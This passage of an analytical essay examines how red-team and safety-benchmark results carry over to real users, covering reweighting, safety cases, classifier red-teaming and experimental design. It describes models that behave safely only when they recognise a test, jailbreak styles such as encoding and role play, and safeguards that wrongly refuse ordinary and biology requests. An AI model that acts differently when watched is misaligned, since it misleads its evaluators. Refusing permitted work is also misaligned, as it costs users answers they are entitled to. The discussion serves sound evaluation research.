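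A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. This closely resembles the Hawthorne effect in trials with people, where participants change their behaviour because they know researchers are studying them. Dahabreh and colleagues explicitly assume that taking part in a trial affects outcomes only through the treatment.

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot recognises half of the sensitive test prompts as tests and always answers those safely. The measured harm rate for the class falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the formula gives 7.25 harmful responses per 100,000 user requests instead of 14.5. Running more prompts of the same sort would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Adding different evaluations may not help much either. Kaur argues that if a model uses one strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the results together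 can reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests, which researchers can try to measure. A model can recognise a test only from its input, so prompts taken from real conversations should make tests harder to recognise, provided the surrounding set-up is also realistic.

Differences in wording can also make the rate unstable, even when the topic stays the same. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however someone phrases the request. Published attacks have exploited this gap by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play.

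In the running example, the red team's 20% harm rate on hostile prompts could be an average of two very different rates. Suppose three-quarters of its hostile prompts are blunt and succeed 5% of the time, while the rest are disguised and succeed 65% of the time. If only 2% of users' hostile requests are disguised, the harm rate on users' hostile requests is 6.2%. Hostile requests then cause about 6 harmful responses per 100,000 total requests, not 20. Splitting the hostile class into blunt and disguised prompts would fix the estimate, but the developer would need to know how common each kind is in real traffic.

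Sometimes the relevant feature belongs to the setting rather than the individual. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) studies over 100 replications of a natural experiment on family size. The experiment compares parents whose first two children are the same sex with parents who have a boy and a girl, to see whether they have a third child and whether the mother works. When the researchers used results from some countries and years to predict the effect in others, characteristics of the setting reduced their errors more than characteristics of individual mothers did.

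Dehejia and colleagues attribute this partly to how few facts their data included about each mother, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. They also found that the influence of individual characteristics depended on the setting. A chatbot's setting includes its hidden instructions, its tools and the product around it. The same hostile sentence may be harmless in a bare chat window but dangerous when the model can send emails, and a type defined only by the prompt's text would include both cases.

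### Errors in the shares

A developer with a product already in use can classify its traffic to estimate the share of each type of request, but small classification errors can greatly distort the estimates for rare types. Suppose an automatic classifier finds every hostile request in the running example but also labels 1% of ordinary requests as hostile. Hostile requests then appear to make up 1.07% of traffic instead of 0.1%. With the red team's harm rate of 20%, the formula gives 214 harmful responses to hostile requests per 100,000 total requests, more than ten times the correct number.

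Many benchmark reports omit estimates of how common the relevant requests are in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on proportions of passes and failures. They recommend combining failure rates with these estimates. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores differed tenfold in the resulting estimate of risk.

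Even a perfect count of last month's traffic describes only last month's users. A new model may attract different users, and attackers may change what they send once a safeguard is in place.

### Carrying over a ratio or a difference

A developer who only wants to know what a safeguard will change doesn't need full stability. The safeguard's effect within each type must be the same in testing and deployment, but the harm rates can differ. The effect can be measured as a ratio, such as "a tenth of the previous rate", or as a difference, such as "18 percentage points lower", and the two rarely both carry over.

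Suppose a safeguard multiplies a type's harm rate by the same ratio, r, in the test and among users. If the rate without the safeguard is a in the test and b among users, the reductions are a(1 − r) and b(1 − r). These are equal only if r is 1, meaning the safeguard does nothing, or if a equals b, meaning the original rates were the same. In *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) prove this for trials in general and conclude that researchers must largely choose between assuming the same ratio and assuming the same reduction.

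For hostile prompts in the running example, the safeguard lowers the harm rate from 20% to 2% on the test. Suppose the rate among users' hostile requests is only 5% without the safeguard. If the safeguard reduces this rate by the same ratio, the new rate will be 0.5%. Subtracting the same 18 percentage points would instead give minus 13%, which is impossible. The ratio is the natural choice if the safeguard is a filter that catches nine in ten harmful responses, however many the model produces.

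A different safeguard could reverse this. Suppose it blocks one trick, which causes harmful responses to 4% of hostile requests both in the test and among users. Causes it doesn't affect add 16 percentage points in the test and 1 point among users. The safeguard lowers the rate from 20% to 16% in the test and from 5% to 1% among users. The difference is 4 points in both cases, but the ratio is 0.8 in the test and 0.2 among users. A developer who applied the test ratio to users would expect their rate to fall only to 4%.

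Many epidemiologists believe that ratios generally carry over better than differences. Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason for this to be true in general, and recommend considering each case on its merits. Deaton and Cartwright, who are more sceptical, doubt the claim that results from medical trials agree across settings when expressed as relative effects, and say it is certainly false in economics. For a safeguard, the best guide to choosing between a ratio and a difference is how the safeguard works. A developer who doesn't know whether it removes a fixed proportion of failures or a particular group of them has little basis for the choice.

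The ratio has one practical advantage for a product already in use. Dahabreh and colleagues consider a new treatment that researchers have tested in a trial, while everyone in the target population still receives the old one. They multiply the target population's current rate by the trial's ratio within each type, then average over the population:

users' harm rate with the safeguard = Σₜ (share of t) × (users' current harm rate within t) × (test ratio within t)

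A developer can measure the current rates on live traffic and needs the red team only for the ratios. Comparing these rates with the current rates in the test also helps check the assumptions. If they match within every type, using a ratio or a difference gives the same prediction. Coverage still matters because a test with no ordinary requests provides no ratio for them.

### Bounds when a premise fails

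When a premise fails, a developer can still calculate the range of user harm rates consistent with the remaining information. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions* describes a way to do this when the stability premise fails. Researchers assume a particular gap between the trial and the target population, correct the estimate for it, and repeat the calculation over a range of plausible gaps.

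The table below applies this and similar reasoning to the hypothetical chatbot without its safeguard, relaxing one premise at a time. All ranges assume that the judge makes no errors, and the upper end of the range based on 10,000 ordinary requests is a 95% confidence bound.

| Premise relaxed | What the developer assumes or learns instead | Harmful responses per 100,000 user requests |
|---|---|---|
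| None | All four premises hold | 35.5 |
| Coverage | Nothing about ordinary requests | 34.5 to about 97,000 |
| Coverage | Ordinary requests are no more likely to cause harm than sensitive ones | 34.5 to 520 |
| Coverage | A random 10,000 ordinary requests produce no failures | 34.5 to 64 |
| Stability | Each type's rate may be up to three times too high or too low | 12 to 106 |
| Complete types | Hostile requests succeed 5% of the time if blunt and 65% if disguised, in an unknown mix | 20 to 80 |
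| Known shares | Hostile requests make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of traffic | 25 to 115 |

Without information about ordinary requests, the range is too wide to be useful. Deaton and Cartwright make a similar complaint about bounds on how much a treatment's effect varies between individuals, which they left out of their original article because such bounds are often too wide to be informative. Here, testing ten thousand ordinary requests lowers the top of the range from about 97,000 to 64, while adding any number of hostile prompts would not change it.

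A developer can sometimes choose a policy even when the bounds on the harm rate are wide. In the two classes that the red team tested, the safeguard prevents 20.9 harmful responses per 100,000 user requests, assuming that the other premises hold. To outweigh this benefit, it would have to cause harm in more than about one in 4,600 ordinary requests that would otherwise have gone well. The developer can't rule that out from the red-team results, but may be able to rule it out from an understanding of how the safeguard works, even without a useful estimate of the harm rate on ordinary requests.

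## Which policy question is being asked: average harm, worst case or cost to ordinary users

So far, the running example has assumed that the safeguard blocks no legitimate requests. Suppose it does block some, 0.5% of ordinary ones and 5% of sensitive ones. Out of 100,000 user requests, it then wrongly refuses 485 ordinary and 145 sensitive ones, 630 in all. It prevents 20.9 harmful responses over the same requests, so it refuses about 30 legitimate requests for each harmful response it prevents.

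On the red-team set's 200 sensitive prompts, the safeguard prevents 144 harmful responses and causes about 10 wrongful refusals, which testers may not count. Reweighting these prompts to match user traffic recovers the 145 wrongful refusals of sensitive requests, but misses the other 485 because the set contains no ordinary prompts. Leaving out ordinary requests had little effect on the estimate of harm, since they cause less than 3% of it, but they account for 77% of the wrongful refusals.

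How much it matters whether test prompts represent all users depends on how the developer chooses a policy. It might look for the best balance of harm and cost, averaged over all users. It might set a limit on the worst outcome and reject any policy that could exceed it. Or it might decide separately for each group of users or requests. These criteria require different facts about users, and a developer who limits the worst outcome sometimes doesn't need a population estimate.

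### Averaging harm and cost over users

An average needs an exchange rate between harms and refusals. If one harmful response counts as much as w wrongful refusals, the safeguard's net gain, measured in refusals, is

net gain = Σₜ (number of requests of type t) × [w × (fall in harm rate within t) − (wrongful-refusal rate within t)]

With w set at 40, the options compare as follows.

| Where the safeguard is on | Harms prevented per 100,000 requests | Wrongful refusals | Net gain |
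|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20.9 | 630 | 206 |
| Sensitive and hostile requests | 20.9 | 145 | 691 |
| Hostile requests only | 18 | 0 | 720 |

At w = 40, a developer who counted only the costs that the red team could see would calculate a gain of 691 from blanket use, more than three times the true gain. At w = 20, the developer would calculate a gain of 273, when blanket use would produce a loss of 212.

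If one harm counts as much as 30 refusals, blanket use breaks even. Covering sensitive requests is worthwhile only if one harm counts as more than 50. No test can determine how many refusals a harm should count as (w), and few provide much information about how bad each harm is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. In practice, a developer would also need several values of w, because with a single value, a careless answer about drug doses and detailed help with a weapon would count as equally bad.

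How bad a block is for the user depends on what the user gets instead. When a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 triggers, a less capable model answers, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than an outright refusal. If such an answer were only a quarter as bad for the user as a refusal, and the weaker model caused none of the harm, applying the safeguard to every request in the example would gain about 679, and applying it only to sensitive and hostile requests would gain about 800. The best policy would then include sensitive requests, even though the safeguard blocks the same prompts in either case.

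### The case against averaging

The formula treats the mix of requests in deployment as fixed, but attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them, so the mix depends partly on the policy.

In the example, the safeguard cuts the success rate of hostile requests from 20% to 2%. If attackers respond by trying ten times as often, 1,000 hostile requests produce 20 harmful responses, as many as 100 did without the safeguard. Blanket use then loses 514 instead of gaining 206. Blanket use stops being worthwhile once hostile traffic grows to about 3.6 times its original volume. If half the attackers gave up instead, the gain would rise only to 246, because the safeguard had already removed most of the harm.

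Averages are even less reassuring when attackers can learn from one another. The 2% might come from fifty styles of attack, one of which always works while the other forty-nine never do. Once the successful style becomes known, all 100 hostile requests could succeed. The relevant measure is then the highest success rate among the attacks that someone can find, regardless of each attack's share of traffic. A red team that finds the successful attack has measured that rate directly.

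Wang and colleagues argue that realistic tests should limit how often attackers can query a model, because its developer can also adapt, by patching weaknesses and banning users. But a safeguard that has to withstand probing can wrongly restrict more ordinary users. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. It later made the restrictions visible, called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives.

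For catastrophic harm, even the averaging criterion may not require a population estimate. Suppose one successful attack would be as bad as ten million wrongful refusals. Applying the safeguard to every request would then be justified if it prevented at least one success per 1.6 billion requests, a rate too low to measure by sampling user traffic. If a red team finds a reliable way to get catastrophic help, and a determined attacker could find it too, that one failure may justify withholding the model or adding a safeguard.

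A failed search is much weaker grounds for release, partly because testers may not represent highly skilled attackers, as CSET points out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A paid red-team programme found no universal jailbreak for this version, meaning a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

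### From evasion effort to expected misuse

A limit on catastrophic harm therefore needs more support than unsuccessful red-team attacks. A safety case can provide that support through a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) constructs one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the assistant adds no more than some limit, T, to the expected harm.

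First, experts write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how much time each tester spends evading the safeguards for a given number of answers. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add. An "uplift model" then converts effort into harm. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

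where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t). If a novice needs time s to make a set of requests without safeguards and extra time E to evade them, the chance of success after s + E with safeguards equals the chance after s without them. Subtracting the expected harm in a world without the assistant gives the harm that the assistant adds.

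As an invented example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and an unguarded assistant gives anyone who works for 10 weeks a 5% chance of success. If 20% persist that long, an average of one attempt a year succeeds. If safeguards take another 10 weeks to evade and only 4% persist for the full 20 weeks, the average falls to 0.2 successes a year. Without any assistant, reaching the same 5% chance takes 30 weeks and 1% persist, so the average is 0.05. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.15 successes a year, compared with 0.95 for the unguarded one.

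The red team supplies only the 10 weeks of evasion time. This method doesn't require knowing what share of user traffic is hostile, but it does require estimates of the number of attempts and the persistence of novices, which Clymer and colleagues leave to expert judgement. The transport problem therefore applies to these two quantities instead.

The new assumptions are easier to meet in one respect. The safety case requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than novice attackers, with competitive resources and strong incentives, but it does not require equal failure rates for testers' and users' prompts. If the red-teamers are much better, the 
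estimate of risk is too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly recommends giving the red team extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. It also acknowledges that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

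The other assumptions are demanding. Clymer and colleagues require the test requests to represent those of real attackers, and the model to behave in deployment as it did in the test. Their uplift model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts a year, and that novices would make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an assistant without safeguards. They say some of the uplift model's assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

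Independence is especially doubtful because people share jailbreaks. If someone published a method that reduced evasion time to nearly zero, the invented example would return to one success a year. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the developer keep red-teaming after release and correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need that long to use it. They leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days.

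In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a simpler model for Anthropic's first classifiers, treating a dangerous project as a series of steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer. If the attacker needed detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of success would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if one bypass worked either at every step or at none, the chance would stay at 60% regardless of the number of steps. Sharma and colleagues describe the model as illustrative, with simplifying assumptions that include independence.

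### What ordinary traffic reveals

Neither the average-harm nor the worst-case calculation includes wrongful refusals. This is the main objection to judging a policy by its worst case alone, because a developer can block every known failure if it is willing to block enough legitimate requests. The developer can only measure how many legitimate requests it blocks by using ordinary traffic.

The system that Sharma and colleagues red-teamed is an extreme example. They invited 405 people to try to get it to answer ten harmful questions, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would provide. But the system would have been unusable, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. If it refused that share of requests in the running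 example and prevented all 35.5 harms, users would lose more than 1,200 answers for each harm prevented.

Later systems refused far less.

| Safeguard | Test against attacks | Published figure for live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | None of 113 reports answered all ten questions | About 44% refused |
| Improved classifiers for the same kinds of weapon (Sharma and colleagues) | Fewer successes on a sample of the earlier attacks | About 1.74% refused |
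| Classifiers for chemical weapons only (Sharma and colleagues) | Over 95% of automated attacks blocked | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Production system (Cunningham and colleagues) | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| Fable 5 at launch (Anthropic) | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bounty programme | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |

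These rates aren't directly comparable. The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% is a share of all queries in a month when the system ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. A session can contain many queries, and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. The rates also don't separate wrongful refusals from justified ones. If hostile requests made up 0.1% of traffic, as in the running example, most refusals at the higher rates would have to be wrongful, but all of the production system's flags could be justified.

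The refusal rate fell sharply after the prototype, but the evidence changed too. Human red-teamers had attacked the prototype directly, while the improved version for the same weapons was tested only on a sample of those earlier attacks. Sharma and colleagues note that those results may not be fully representative. A developer can't combine the prototype's red-team record with its successor's refusal rate, because no single system achieved both.

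Cunningham and colleagues report both flag rates and red-team results for the same systems, and the two measures can favour different choices. Their production system flagged 50 queries per 100,000, while an earlier two-stage system flagged 36. The production system looks better in red-teaming, with one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against five in 569,000. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But if the two systems were equally robust, testers would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none nearly half the time. Robustness alone is therefore a weak reason to accept 14 more flags per 100,000 queries. The production system also needs only about an eighth as much computing power, which neither measure takes into account.

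Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier study. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the improvement on live traffic may be much smaller than that contrast suggests.

An overall refusal rate can hide how often a model refuses a small group of legitimate users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, tested models on toxin sequences and benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 76.4%, a difference within the margins of error. On benign sequences, Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% and Opus 4.8 only 6.6%. A red team that used only toxins could have concluded that the models were about equally cautious, but legitimate biologists would have found Opus 4.8 far more useful. These were benchmark tests, so they don't show how often live users are refused.

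Biologists also bore much of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, which suggests that most of the original blocks added little protection.

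Responding to a single failure can also cut off ordinary users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of it, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws and reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but if its tests were right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

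Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more benign coding and debugging requests, but it didn't say how many, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix is worth the extra false positives.

A worst-case rule therefore needs some measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easily attackers can discover them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works. None of the four measures depends on the share of users who are attackers, so a developer could use the scale without estimating that share.

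### A separate rule for each group

If the developer can treat groups differently, it needs to know only whether the safeguard does more good than harm within each group. For hostile requests in the running example, an 18-point fall in the harm rate easily justifies the safeguard. For sensitive requests, the harm rate falls by 0.1 points, which is worth 4 points of refusals at w = 40. The refusal rate is 5%, so the safeguard isn't justified for that group. For ordinary requests, the safeguard has no benefit. A group's size multiplies the good and the harm equally, so the developer can decide for each group without knowing its share of traffic.

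The effects measured within each group still have to hold for users outside the test. Also, 200 sensitive prompts are far too few to detect a 0.1-point fall in the harm rate. Deciding which groups deserve more testing is a separate design problem.

The developer also has to tell which group a user belongs to, and the text of a request may not be enough. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from tasks such as developing software exploits, which both criminals and professional security testers carry out. These uses differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, so the company plans to keep blocking such tasks until it can better limit access to trusted people.

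OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) similarly combines basic safeguards for all users with a trial of wider access for people defending computer systems. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the model released with that programme, OpenAI also sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and invited users doing high-risk work to apply for trusted access. It judged the safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This standard sets a limit on harm rather than averaging harms and costs. OpenAI may also temporarily limit a customer's access when signs of suspicious activity pass certain thresholds (*Cybersecurity checks*).

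Errors in recognising the groups reduce the benefit of separate rules. If a detector never flags a legitimate request, applying the safeguard only to flagged requests is better than applying it to all requests, as long as the detector flags more than 29% of hostile ones. Suppose instead that the detector flags every hostile request but also 1% of ordinary ones, or 970 per 100,000 requests. If the safeguard wrongly refuses 0.5% of those 970, the same rate as for ordinary requests in general, it refuses only about five. But the ordinary requests that the detector wrongly flags may be the same ones that the safeguard wrongly refuses. In the worst case, all 485 wrongful refusals under blanket use remain, and the net gain falls from 720 to 235.

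The share of traffic that is hostile then matters again, because the flagged group contains both hostile and ordinary requests. If hostile requests were a tenth as common, the same rule would gain 72 on them and lose up to 485 on ordinary requests. Attackers also have a reason to pose as legitimate professionals once those users face fewer restrictions, so a detector that recognised the red team's requests may miss more of the hostile requests that arrive after release.

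## Deliberate or random assignment within one trial

Testers measure a safeguard's effect by comparing responses with and without it. If each test prompt goes to only one version of the system, testers can assign them to versions randomly or deliberately, regardless of how they selected the prompts.

An experimenter who knows nothing useful about the units beforehand has good reason to both select and assign them at random. In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) study how to sample n units from a population, assign a treatment and estimate its average effect on the whole population. They look for the procedure with the smallest worst-case squared error over all possible patterns of yes-or-no outcomes. One optimal procedure is to draw a simple random sample, toss a fair coin to assign each unit, and shrink the estimate towards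 zero. In a very large population, the worst-case squared error is 1/(1 + √n)², so 100 units give a typical error of about 9 percentage points. Hull (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, reached the same conclusion about the coin tosses.

Testers usually know something about their prompts, such as how often each one made an earlier model fail. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that random assignment wastes such information.

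### Kasy's argument

Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, treats assignment as a decision problem with four premises:

1. The experimenter already has the sample and knows some features of each unit, called covariates.
2. The aim is to estimate the treatment's average effect, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate.
3. Every possible assignment has an expected loss. The experimenter can calculate it by averaging over chance variation in the outcomes and over a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how the covariates affect outcomes.
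4. A lottery only picks one of these assignments. The draw reveals nothing about the world and doesn't change the loss in any other way.

If the lottery picks assignment a with probability p(a), then

expected loss of the lottery = Σₐ p(a) × (expected loss of a)

A lottery's expected error is an average over the assignments it could produce. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so some fixed assignment does at least as well as any lottery. It does strictly better unless all the assignments the lottery could produce tie for best. When the experimenter has no covariates, all assignments with the same group sizes tie, so a lottery among them does as well as any one of them. Ties are rare when the covariates are detailed enough to make every unit different. Kasy compares random assignment to adding random noise to a finished estimate, which creates no bias but never makes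 the estimate more accurate.

Kasy's example has four units, which here can be four prompts with difficulty ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a judge scores each response for harm. The expected score is the difficulty rating plus 1 without the safeguard and the rating itself with it, so the safeguard's true effect is to lower the score by 1 point. Each score also varies by chance, with a variance of 1. Testers run two prompts with the safeguard and the other two without it, and estimate the effect from the difference in average scores. The expected squared error of this estimate is the squared bias from unequal difficulty plus a variance of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

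| Prompts that get the safeguard | Size of bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 0 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 |

Choosing at random among all six assignments gives an expected squared error of about 2.7. Pairing prompt 0 with prompt 1 and prompt 2 with prompt 3, then tossing a coin within each pair, rules out the two worst assignments and lowers the error to 1.5. Deliberately giving the safeguard to prompts 1 and 2 instead lowers it to 1. If scores rose with the square of the difficulty rating, the three errors would be 17.3, 7.5 and 5, leaving the ranking unchanged.

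In an earlier working paper, *Why Experimenters Should Not Randomize, and What They Should Do Instead*, Kasy applied the method to Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes within each school. Kasy used the records of 8,590 pupils to search for an assignment that balanced sex, race, date of birth, poverty and school without adding places in small classes. Its expected squared error was about 19% lower than that of the actual assignment. In one school, the actual assignment had put far fewer poor pupils in small classes than in regular ones.

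The 19% comes from a calculation under Kasy's prior, and nobody reran the experiment. In Kasy's simulations, the gains ranged from modest to about 20% and were smaller in larger samples.

### The sample was already random

Kasy's experimenter draws a random sample from the population of interest, then assigns treatments within it without randomizing. Better assignment makes the comparison within the sample more accurate, but the random draw connects the sample to the population. However well testers divided the running example's red-team prompts between treatment groups, they would still measure the 90% cut in harm on the test set, not the 59% cut among users. Kasy's theorem therefore doesn't justify using a hand-picked test set as a guide to all users.

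Random sampling also helps make a fixed assignment fair. Kasy proves that if the units are independent draws from the population and the assignment depends only on recorded covariates, treated and untreated units with the same covariates differ in expected outcome only because of the treatment. A red team's prompts may not be independent draws. Testers who write prompts one after another tend to improve, so giving the first half of the list to one version would confuse the safeguard's effect with the effect of practice. When the order of the data matters, Kasy records each unit's position as another covariate.

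### Objections to a fixed assignment

The best assignment depends on the experimenter's beliefs about what affects the outcome. Suppose that one tester wrote prompts 0 and 3 in a style that adds 3 points to the harm score, and nobody recorded who wrote what. The supposedly ideal assignment puts both prompts in the same group, so its bias is 3 and its squared error is 10. Choosing at random among all six assignments gives a squared error of about 5.7. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013), by the statistician Nathan Kallus, makes the general point that complete randomisation is the best protection against the worst case when the experimenter doesn't know how covariates relate to outcomes. In complete randomisation, a fixed number of units get the treatment and every such assignment is equally likely.

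Kasy replies that the prior is needed only to choose the assignment, and that analysts can ignore it afterwards and compare averages. In the working paper's simulations, assignments designed with one prior still did better than random ones when Kasy evaluated them under another. But those priors differed only in how much weight they gave to one recorded covariate. Leaving out an important covariate, such as the tester's style, is a much worse mistake.

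Even with the right covariates, balance helps only to the extent that they predict the outcome. A World Bank blog post on development experiments reports that measures such as a firm's profits often have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 with their own earlier values. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so perfect balance on last year's profits would remove only 9% to 25% of the variance. In data on small firms in Sri Lanka, choosing the most balanced of many random assignments did only slightly better than using a single random assignment with a sample of 30, and no better with 300. The post recommends optimising the assignment only for very small samples with outcomes that earlier measurements predict well. By that standard, a red team would gain most from optimising when it runs a few expensive attacks and has good records of how similar ones did before.

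Without a lottery, the analyst also loses a simple test of whether a result could be due to chance. In randomisation inference, the analyst assumes that the treatment made no difference to any unit, recalculates the result for every assignment the lottery could have produced, and finds the share of results at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value, so with six equally likely assignments it can't be lower than 1/6. With one fixed assignment, the analyst has no other results for comparison. Kasy accepts this but argues that such tests can't be the best solution to any decision problem. As a compromise, Kasy suggests choosing randomly among assignments with low expected error.

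An experimenter could also cheat by giving the safeguard the prompts that it handles best. Kasy answers that this works only if the analyst ignores the covariates behind the assignment. However, a developer may know things about its model that the recorded covariates don't capture, and no outside analyst could correct for those. Random assignment doesn't prevent cheating either unless a third party checks it, because the experimenter can keep drawing until the result looks favourable. Kasy's more useful suggestion here is to divide the prompts into two balanced groups, then toss a coin to decide which group gets the safeguard. In the four-prompt example, the coin would decide whether prompts 1 and 2 or prompts 0 and 3 get it, with no loss of accuracy.

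### Convincing a sceptic

Kasy's experimenter has to satisfy only one set of beliefs. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, add an audience that doesn't share them. Their experimenter tests a treatment on N people and then decides whether everyone in the population should get it. The experimenter chooses a design to maximise

λ × (expected success rate under the experimenter's own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected success rate under the least favourable prior in the audience)

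If λ is 1, the experimenter cares only about their own beliefs, and a fixed assignment is at least as good as any random one. If every data point is also valuable, a single fixed assignment is strictly best for almost any prior, even when λ is slightly below 1.

The result changes when the audience has some weight and the sample is large. Banerjee and colleagues assume that, for any fixed assignment, someone in the audience holds beliefs under which the data can't settle which policy is better. That person would still expect a loss of at least ξ, even after learning the exact success rate of every combination of person and treatment that the experiment tried. On the combined measure above, a fixed assignment then falls short of the best attainable result by more than (1 − λ)ξ, however large the experiment. A standard randomised trial falls short by at most 1/√N. Randomisation is therefore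 certain to be better once

N > 1 / [(1 − λ)ξ]²

In the example that Banerjee and colleagues use to show that such an audience can exist, ξ is 1/8. The threshold is then 256 people if the experimenter gives the audience half the weight, and 6,400 if the experimenter gives it a tenth. Randomisation may become better with fewer people, because the theorem relies on bounds that are probably loose.

The assumption about ξ is plausible only if units stay different from one another as the sample grows. If there were only a few types of interchangeable prompts, a large fixed test could try every type on both versions, leaving the sceptic no reason for doubt.

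Kasy also considered the worst case and still found no advantage in a lottery. The disagreement is about whether the sceptic objects before or after the draw. Suppose four prompts with the same difficulty rating are split into two groups of two, and a sceptic suspects that two of them share an unrecorded quirk that adds 3 points to each score. The squared error is 10 if those two prompts are in the same group and 1 if they are not. With any fixed assignment, the sceptic can name two prompts in the same group, so the error is 10. With a lottery, two prompts named before the draw land in the same group only a third of the time, so the expected error is (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4. If the sceptic can name the prompts after the draw, the error is 10 again.

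Kasy's proof lets the worst case depend on the draw, while Banerjee and colleagues fix it beforehand. In a 2018 talk, *Causality and randomization*, Kasy acknowledged that lotteries can be optimal when the worst case is fixed first, but objected that this requires an audience that doesn't mind unbalanced groups as long as chance produced them. Banerjee and colleagues partly agree, writing that people with different beliefs can agree on a lottery in advance, but that someone may well find fault with the assignment on inspecting it afterwards. A lottery is therefore most persuasive when sceptics approve the procedure before the draw.

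Other work on worst cases also favours some randomness. Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, shows that the design with the smallest worst-case variance generally involves random assignment, even if the experimenter knows something about how covariates relate to outcomes. It usually randomises more than which of two fixed groups gets the treatment. Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonizing Fully Optimal Designs with Classic Randomization in Fixed Trial Experiments*, found that pure randomisation beats full optimisation on their criterion, but that the best design lies between the two.

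### Redrawing until the groups are balanced

Rerandomisation is a widely used compromise. The experimenter chooses a measure of balance and a threshold in advance, then draws random assignments until one meets the threshold. In the four-prompt example, rejecting any draw in which the groups' average difficulty differs by more than 1 point leaves four assignments and an expected error of 1.5. Rejecting every draw in which the averages differ leaves two assignments, with an error of 1.

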